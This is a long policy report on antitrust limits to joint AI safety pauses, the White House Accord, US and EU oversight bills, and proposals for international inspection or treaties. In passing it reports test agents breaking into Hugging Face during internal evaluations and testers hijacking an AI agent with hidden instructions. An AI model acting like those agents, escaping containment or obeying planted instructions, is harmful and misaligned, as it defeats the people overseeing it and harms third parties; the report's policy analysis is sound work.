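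The plaintiffs object to rivals settling among themselves how to respond to safety concerns, but they don't claim that the concerns are fake. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they accept each company's right to slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

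The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to prove an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" could express an opinion without promising anything, and OpenAI and Google also said they supported the general idea. Their case would be stronger if the plaintiffs could show that the companies then changed their plans together.

A lawsuit in the same court over computer memory shows what such evidence can look like. In November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss claims that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had conspired to restrict supply. According to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the three companies cut production at the same time and wound down the same older products, and they point to a price rise of 171.8% in a year. AI subscribers would struggle to produce a comparable figure, because nobody knows how good the models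 would have been without the alleged agreement.

The case is at an early stage, and as of early December the court does not appear to have decided whether the plaintiffs have a valid claim. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

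### What protection can developers get?

Developers can reduce their risk in several ways. The most important difference is whether a method protects them only from the government or also from customers and rivals who sue.

| Route | What it covers | Effect on private lawsuits | Would it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A plan that companies describe to the Justice Department | None | Only if the department approved it |
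| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Exchanges of technical threat information | None | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and standards | Can limit damages to actual losses | Probably not |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Actions under a plan that the government has approved | Gives companies a defence | Possibly |
| New legislation | Whatever Congress chooses | Can prevent them | Yes |

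A company requests a business review letter by describing to the Justice Department what it wants to do. The department can answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. It can change its mind later. Just Security warns that reviews often take months, which is too slow for much AI research. Companies could wait that long to start a long-lasting testing programme, but not to respond to a new jailbreak.

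In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement was about technical details such as the signature of an attack, not prices or business plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law when companies use them to counter cyber threats. The exemption may cover information about flaws that let attackers into an AI system, but it might not cover a warning that a model deceives its testers. The law also has an expiry date, so companies can rely on the exemption only while Congress keeps renewing it.

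The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture owe only actual damages rather than triple. For example, if 10 million subscribers each lost $10, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Felstead thinks the Act would cover joint work on testing methods. But the Act requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their products, so it would probably not cover a pause.

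The Act protects standards organisations too, if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body controlled by only three leading developers might not meet these conditions. Even if it did, this part of the Act would protect the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president or a delegate sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that stay within the approved plan then have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this route as recently as December 2025, when the Justice Department approved an Energy Department agreement with private companies, according to PRIA's *Defense Act Trumps Antitrust in Energy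 Deal Approval* (2025).

An AI slowdown would be an unusual use of section 708, because officials have generally used it to get more of something, such as medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it this way, they would have to accept that AI threatens national defence. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so his administration might be more willing to sponsor an agreement on cyber attacks than one on loss of control.

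### How oil companies got supervised immunity

The oil industry shows how the government can allow competitors to cooperate closely in an emergency. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, the United States and other importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to share oil if supplies fell by 7% or more. Only the oil companies knew where the cargoes were and could redirect them, so they would have to exchange confidential supply data and decide together who would deliver to whom. Without special protection, that could look like dividing up a market.

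Congress gave them a defence in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. It works in five steps:

1. Officials and companies draw up a voluntary agreement and a plan of action.
2. The attorney general reviews the agreement after consulting the FTC, and it cannot take effect without approval.
3. Federal officials attend the companies' meetings, and somebody keeps a full record.
4. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor what the companies do.
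5. A company facing a lawsuit must prove that it followed the plan, and it loses the defence if it meant to harm competition.

The companies rehearsed the sharing system several times in the 1970s and 1980s. But governments relied on releasing stored oil during the disruptions of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022. The arrangement shows that supervised immunity can last for decades, but those episodes provide little evidence of whether the supervisors would catch companies that abused it under pressure.

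AI developers could use a similar procedure for a pause. A federal official would chair their meetings, antitrust lawyers would keep the discussion away from prices and customers, and the plan would name the dangerous capability that starts the pause and the test that ends it. The government would need staff who understood the evidence, because the developers would know far more about their models than anyone supervising them. AI developers would also be asking permission to hold something back, whereas oil companies would have cooperated to keep customers supplied.

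### Felstead's proposal and the case against exemptions

Felstead doubts that most genuine safety work is illegal, but argues that uncertainty about the law is enough to deter companies from it. He considers new legislation the clearest and most lasting solution, but expects gridlock in Congress to obstruct it.

The first, based on the 2015 cybersecurity law, is an exemption for exchanging information or help to reduce the risks of frontier models. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill along these lines, which would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead also wants to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger. Companies would have to agree on them through an open process, with a time limit and a way for others to review them.

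Under the amendment, courts would judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. But the Act directs them to consider factors that affect competition, so a judge might still refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe in the pause's favor. Congress would probably have to state explicitly that safety counts and specify who decides whether a pause is necessary.

Most antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many wanted agency guidance. Some feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request a ruse.

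These objections are strongest against a general exemption for agreements to slow down. The leading companies could use it to keep their lead, and their customers would lose the right to challenge them. The objections are weaker against a narrow exemption for warnings about dangerous flaws, because such warnings do little to limit competition and guidance cannot stop private lawsuits like *Buist*. The government could also order a slowdown itself. Companies that pause because the law requires it do not violate the Sherman Act, and officials who answer to voters would be making the decision.

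### How European law differs

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers informal coordination as well as agreements, and exchanging sensitive information can be enough to break it. Like American law, it treats some agreements as harmful by their nature and judges others by their effects.

The main difference is that European companies can try to justify any agreement. They must prove that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that its restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition remains. The European Commission used this exception in 1983 to allow the oil companies' emergency plan.

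Two other decisions suggest how the Commission might view AI agreements. In 1999 it let washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because buyers would save electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. That decision might offer some support for a common release threshold that kept unsafe models off the market. But in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had met legitimately to discuss technology, then used those meetings to limit how far each would improve it.

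## How do governments organise oversight across developers and across borders?

A government can host coordination among AI developers by bringing them together to make promises, or compel it by setting rules and stopping companies that break them. Hosting is quicker and needs no new law, but compulsion also binds companies that would never volunteer. By early December 2026, the US government was mostly hosting, while the European Union had gained powers to compel but had barely used them. Coordination between countries was almost entirely voluntary.

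### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chip maker. The Accord describes four layers of control at each company:

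1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

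The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, but it has no legal force. The National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Companies can keep the audit reports secret, and the Accord does not specify what a board must do if an auditor finds a serious fault.

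Hosting attracted companies that an industry plan could not. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the Accord, although they had opposed a common standards body. But the Accord required little of the companies, because every layer of oversight sits inside the company or answers to it.

Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. One of the three is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had criticised the idea of an antitrust exemption.

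The Force's powers over companies are unclear. MeriTalk reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether the role would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will set up its controls.
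- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. Missing a date breaks no law, but the FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could still face a case.

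### Government testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the US government. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes it as the government's voluntary testing ground for developers.

Voluntary testing by CAISI has led a developer to fix security flaws. In 2025 CAISI staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, the staff could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI doesn't need to ask the developer before testing a model whose weights are public. That year it found that agents built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company,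 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. The government had no general power to license AI, but in the same month it used export controls to stop two Anthropic models.

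Compulsory testing would need many more testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement can bind companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

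### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The table compares them, based mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Independent verification organisations are private assessors that check developers under government rules.

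| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | New in the Senate | Revised since July |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside each company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
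| When the check comes | Before internal use or release | Before release | Through audits; suspension if danger is imminent |
| Approach to standards | Models must meet government standards | Models need a licence | No binding federal safety standards |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's development work if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

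Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, which could help a victim such as Hugging Face. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. CAISI could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

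Under a legal limit on the pace of AI development, each developer would know that its rivals faced the same rule, and none would need a private agreement to slow down. The pace would be harder to measure, because developers and officials could disagree for months about whether a new model was 10% or 50% more capable than the last. They could measure the computing power used to train it fairly easily, but a limit on computing power alone would miss progress from better training methods.

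The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, which means the middle of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the secretary might have to decide whether to stop a model with no government evaluators inside the company to explain what the model could do.

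MONITOR's licensing system has the opposite weakness, because a slow regulator could hold back a safe model. A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review whether a model could help with cyber attacks or weapons, with the option of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from an understaffed agency, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the testers fell behind.

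### Would these laws have reached the July incident?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, so a law that covers only products on sale could miss them. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, has this gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. For the systems it covers, the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

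The SAFE AI Act would come closer, because it requires checks before a company uses a model internally. But somebody still has to run the first dangerous test, and an evaluator who arrived only for those checks might be too late. An evaluator with continuing access could question the test's containment before it began.

### What could become law?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Bills that do not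 pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

States may act sooner. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed going much further by letting the state order an emergency shutdown, place independent evaluators at every major AI company and cap the computing power that companies let AI systems use for AI research. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, but the proposals still need legislation.

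Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks California may matter more than Congress because most of the leading companies could not move their researchers out in time to escape its rules. Separate state rules have a drawback, though, since two states could require incompatible tests. An earlier federal draft was meant to prevent this by overriding state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the override.

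### The European Union can already compel

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that the American bills only propose. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, demand changes and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still obey the law, whereas a company that stayed out of the White House Accord would have no obligations under it.

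By early December 2026, the Commission had asked questions but had not announced a penalty for the summer's break-ins. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes the Commission's inquiries into how the two companies contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

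The outcome of the investigations could depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption generally applies to such work, and some lawyers argue that it covers the tests that went wrong. The Commission could reply that a provider's duty to manage serious risks lasts for a model's whole life. If the lawyers are right, European law has much the same gap as the Kill Switch Act, despite its stronger penalties.

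European and American rules may still converge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A shared requirement would make it easier for a company to comply in both places, though a published framework does not show what happens inside the company's test environments.

### A network of national institutes

Government testers also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States and the United Kingdom had already dropped "safety"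 from their institutes' names.

The network held three rounds of joint tests in its first year, partly to learn whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results. In one round, Singapore led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether the models would help with crime, privacy violations and other harms. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. AI graders also varied in how closely they matched human graders, so a country that relied on automated grading could misjudge a model in its own language.

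Another round tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain the work on hacking. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, because small choices about an agent's tools or instructions can change what it manages to do. Shared methods help developers, who would otherwise face different tests in each country, but the network cannot make a developer submit a model or fix a flaw.

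### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only that decision and included no inspections. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, but by early December 2026 the two governments did not appear to have announced any common limit on the development of AI.

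Some people who build the technology support going further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Chinese and Western scientists had reached a similar conclusion at a 2024 meeting in Beijing, agreeing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

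Official Chinese writing has moved in the same direction. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

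Chinese officials could share the fear without accepting the American plan for dealing with it. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree first, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that his plan would slow everyone down while preserving an American lead. They would probably want to know what limits the American companies had accepted and how Chinese experts could verify those limits.

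### An inspection agency

Researchers have proposed three stronger kinds of international arrangement. The first, an inspection agency, would leave AI development with companies and check that countries enforce common rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors report to a board of governments, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

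In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an agency that would certify countries instead of individual companies. Member states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised AI hardware. The agency could only inspect and certify. Its members would impose the penalties, as importing countries did under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement.

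Inspectors would need a way to check what a data centre's chips had been doing. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a system in three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records that let inspectors confirm which training run produced the snapshot.
3. Governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

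Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company uses 1% of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took no part is 0.99, so inspectors who check 300 chips have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing the run. If they check only 100, that chance is about 37%. But random checks work only on chips that the inspectors know about. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to a stronger protocol.

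### A joint development project

Countries could instead build the most advanced AI together. Supporters often compare this to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states pay for shared machines and govern the laboratory through a council. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a much stricter version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

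A joint project would take much more authority from developers than an inspection agency would. Its director would control the staff and the computing power, and would decide whether to start a training run. Governments could verify the project's work by placing their own scientists on its teams. They would still need inspectors to enforce the ban outside the project, so a joint project would not avoid the problem of secret data centres.

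A single project ends the race between companies but leaves no independent rivals who might notice its mistakes. Members could also quarrel over who controls the finished system. CERN's members face less of this problem, because a discovery in particle physics does not usually give one of them power over the others.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty could stop the most dangerous AI work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, would have to keep them in monitored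 facilities.

These limits are low. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The treaty would therefore ban training models much smaller than those the Act would regulate.

The 16-chip rule follows from the same arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice might reach 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model, unless researchers found a much more efficient method. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Limits on research are harder to verify because a few people can do it with little equipment. Scher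 and colleagues suggest combining several verification methods, and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban in American law. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue. A ban in the United States alone would not address that objection, but a treaty that included China would if verification worked.

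The table compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | What participants would delegate | How others would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Inspection and certification | Chip records, site visits and supply tracking |
| Joint development project | The staff, computing power and decisions of the project | Member scientists inside; inspectors elsewhere |
| Treaty halting superintelligence | Monitoring of chips; states enforce the ban | Chip registers, monitored sites and checks on research |

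### Where these arrangements sit on the scale

The next table shows which of the six forms each arrangement most resembles, and whether governments only host it or can compel companies to act.

| Arrangement | Nearest form | Host or compel? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Parallel arrangement, with a standing forum for its meetings | Hosts |
| Super Intelligence Force | Standing forum of federal agencies | Hosts, on what is public about its powers |
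| CAISI testing | Liaison with each developer separately | Hosts |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Parallel arrangement under a government veto | Would compel |
| EU AI Act | Parallel arrangement under a government veto | Compels |
| Network of national institutes | Standing forum, with parallel tests | Hosts |
| US–China talks | Liaison | Neither directs companies |
| Inspection agency | Joint body | States compel, using its findings |
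| Joint development project | Joint command within the project | Compels, if rival projects are illegal |
| Treaty halting superintelligence | Parallel arrangement, probably with a joint body to inspect | States compel |

Laws fit the scale imperfectly because the scale describes arrangements in which participants choose what authority to give up. A developer does not delegate anything to the European Commission, and can escape the Commission's authority only by leaving the European market. A regulator's veto over a release also falls short of joint command, because the regulator does not direct the company's engineers or tell them what to build instead.

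A host may also become an enforcer. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the export controls of June 2026 had already shown the companies that the US government could stop a model without a new law. That threat may encourage them to keep voluntary promises, but it is a poor substitute for a published rule, because Anthropic's rivals could not know which test result would lead to the same order against them.

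## What transfers from coordination among states to coordination among companies?

Coalitions of states are a good guide to organising joint safety work among AI developers, but a poor guide to enforcing the developers' agreements. An alliance depends on its members' continued consent because no authority stands above them. AI developers are subject to governments, which can enforce agreements between companies but also forbid some that states may make freely.

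The table compares the usual position of each. Particular treaties, contracts and laws can change it.

| Feature | States in a coalition | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Each government's consent | Contracts and the law |
| Enforcement | Retaliation, lost reputation or lost help; rarely a court | Courts and regulators, if the agreement is lawful |
| Exit | A government can withdraw its forces, at a political cost | A company can leave a voluntary body, but can escape a legal duty only by leaving the market or changing its business |
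| Secrecy | Allies choose which military secrets to share | Partners could use trade secrets to compete |
| Free-riding | Small allies can rely on large ones | Rivals can use shared safety work without paying, unless a regulator charges them |
| Accountability to the public | Through elections, in democracies | Mainly through laws, lawsuits and regulators |
| Ability to refuse an order | Governments keep national command and can set reservations | Contracts can allow refusal of a private order; a company must usually challenge a government order in court |

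Company staff are also harder to command than soldiers, who can face a court martial for disobeying an order. An engineer can resign and join a rival, so someone directing staff from several companies would depend heavily on the staff's goodwill, even with a strong contract.

### What difference does a government make?

The US government can restrain an AI developer, whereas NATO has no comparable power over a member's army. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

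For a light form such as liaison, the law makes cooperation more dependable between companies than between states, but it also limits what companies can discuss. Two governments can tell each other which weapons they plan to build and when, but if one leaks the information, the other can do little except complain or stop sharing. Two developers can sign a confidentiality contract and sue over a leak, but they cannot safely exchange prices or launch dates.

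The difference between states and companies is greater for joint command. Antitrust law can restrict agreements between companies, but it doesn't stop states from putting their troops under a foreign general or agreeing to build fewer weapons. Even under joint command, though, a government can refuse an order, as Britain did at Pristina airfield in 1999.

Developers could sign a contract that lets one director lead a pooled security team during an intrusion. A court could then award damages against a company that withdrew its engineers too early. If the director could also decide when each company releases its models, the contract might break antitrust law, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

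Companies would probably need a statute or a government-approved plan before they could hand decisions of this kind to a director. With that backing, the director could have more power over companies than a NATO commander has over armies, because the companies' own government would support the director against any company that refused. This holds only for companies under the same government. An agreement between OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek would have many of the weaknesses of an agreement between states.

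### Who pays for the common effort?

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser asked why NATO's larger members tended to spend a greater share of their income on defence. They treated an alliance's protection as a public good, because members benefit whether or not they pay, and protecting one more member may add little to the cost. Each country buys protection only while the benefit to itself exceeds the cost. The largest country has the most to protect, so it keeps buying after smaller allies would have stopped, which lets them spend less.

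An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI developers that share safety test results. Each test costs 4. The nth test is worth 10 − n to a large developer and half as much to a small one.

- Working alone, the large developer would run six tests, since the sixth is worth 4 and the seventh only 3.
- Working alone, the small developer would run two, since the second is worth 4 and the third only 3.5.
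- If they share results, the large developer still runs six. A seventh would be worth only 1.5 to the small developer, so it runs none.

The seventh test would be worth 4.5 to the two developers together, which is more than it costs, but neither has a reason to pay for it alone. The large developer pays for all the tests they do run, and they still run too few.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964, the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 NATO members listed but spent 7.7%, while fighting wars in its African colonies. The rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence is about 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Without Portugal, it is about 0.73.

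Olson and Zeckhauser expect this imbalance to disappear when countries feel exceptionally insecure. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. Members may also contribute more when they benefit privately. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later models in which military spending produces private as well as shared benefits. A developer that runs the common tests would similarly gain skills that its rivals would not.

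Competition could make the shortage worse. A country usually loses nothing when its ally becomes safer, but a large developer could lose customers if its test results helped a smaller rival release a better product. But a government can make every developer pay. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that states collect taxes, and unions demand compulsory membership, because voluntary payments for a public good are usually too low. The mandatory fees that brokerage firms pay to FINRA solve the same problem.

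### Why would a developer accept another's authority?

Lake, a political scientist, explains low defence spending differently. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), a study of many countries, he found that states under another state's partial authority spend significantly less of their national product on defence. He argues that they trade some of their sovereignty for protection, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser would expect low spending even from an ally that gives nothing in return.

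*Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009) describes this authority as an exchange. A dominant state provides order, including protection from violence and some assurance that others will respect property and keep promises. In return, subordinate states accept its right to give certain commands. They might, for example, let it forbid an alliance with another great power but not order them into a war. If the dominant state fails to help them in a crisis, they have less reason to comply.

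A leading AI developer could offer its rivals warnings, testing tools and help against hackers. But a state that protects its allies usually wants them to survive, whereas a developer may gain customers when a rival suffers a security breach. Rivals would therefore have good reason to doubt that the leader would help them when they needed it.

Lake also distinguishes authority that a ruler earns in this way from authority that comes with a legal office. For example, Arnold Schwarzenegger, an actor, gained authority over California when he was elected governor. International law offers few ways to give one state such an office over another, but a government can give a regulator legal authority over companies. The regulator then doesn't need to earn developers' support by protecting them before it can inspect their models.

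### How do cartels keep their members in line?

Cartels provide evidence about competitors that restrain themselves and check whether their rivals do too. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least 7. They averaged 7.4 members, but the number of members had no significant effect on how soon they broke up.

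Four fifths of the cartels exchanged information on sales, production or prices. Some used an outsider to avoid showing each company's figures to its rivals. Fides, a firm in Zurich, collected reports from cartonboard makers and sent back combined totals. Makers of insulated pipe had auditors certify their yearly sales and exchanged the certificates. An auditor could similarly confirm that each AI developer had followed a containment rule without revealing how its models work.

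About a third of the cartels had schemes for handling sales that differed from members' quotas. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a company that sold too much had to slow its sales or buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to collapse on their own, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. The punishment may not have caused the collapse, because members may punish one another when the agreement is already failing.

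Antitrust action ended almost 80% of the cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed earlier research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that newcomers and disputes over terms end more cartels than cheating does. The vitamin B6 cartel broke up after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. A slowdown among American developers could fail in the same way if companies outside it caught up.

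Cartels were also more likely to break up when one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, because a company close to bankruptcy cannot wait for future profits. General interest rates made no significant difference in that study, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's later study of American price-fixing cases, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Whether or not general interest rates matter, an AI developer that urgently needs money would be an unreliable partner in a slowdown.

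### What can cartels tell us about safety agreements?

Cartel research is more useful for designing safety agreements than for predicting how long they would last. The 2010 sample contains only cartels that authorities caught. Very short ones often escape notice, so the sample's average duration is probably higher than the average for all cartels. Some cartels also kept meeting long after they had stopped having much effect on prices.

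The incentives also differ, because a successful cartel raises its members' profits, while a safety agreement may cost its members money and mostly protect other people. But cartels have to hide and cannot enforce their promises in court. A lawful safety agreement could use public inspections, contracts and regulators, which might help it last longer.
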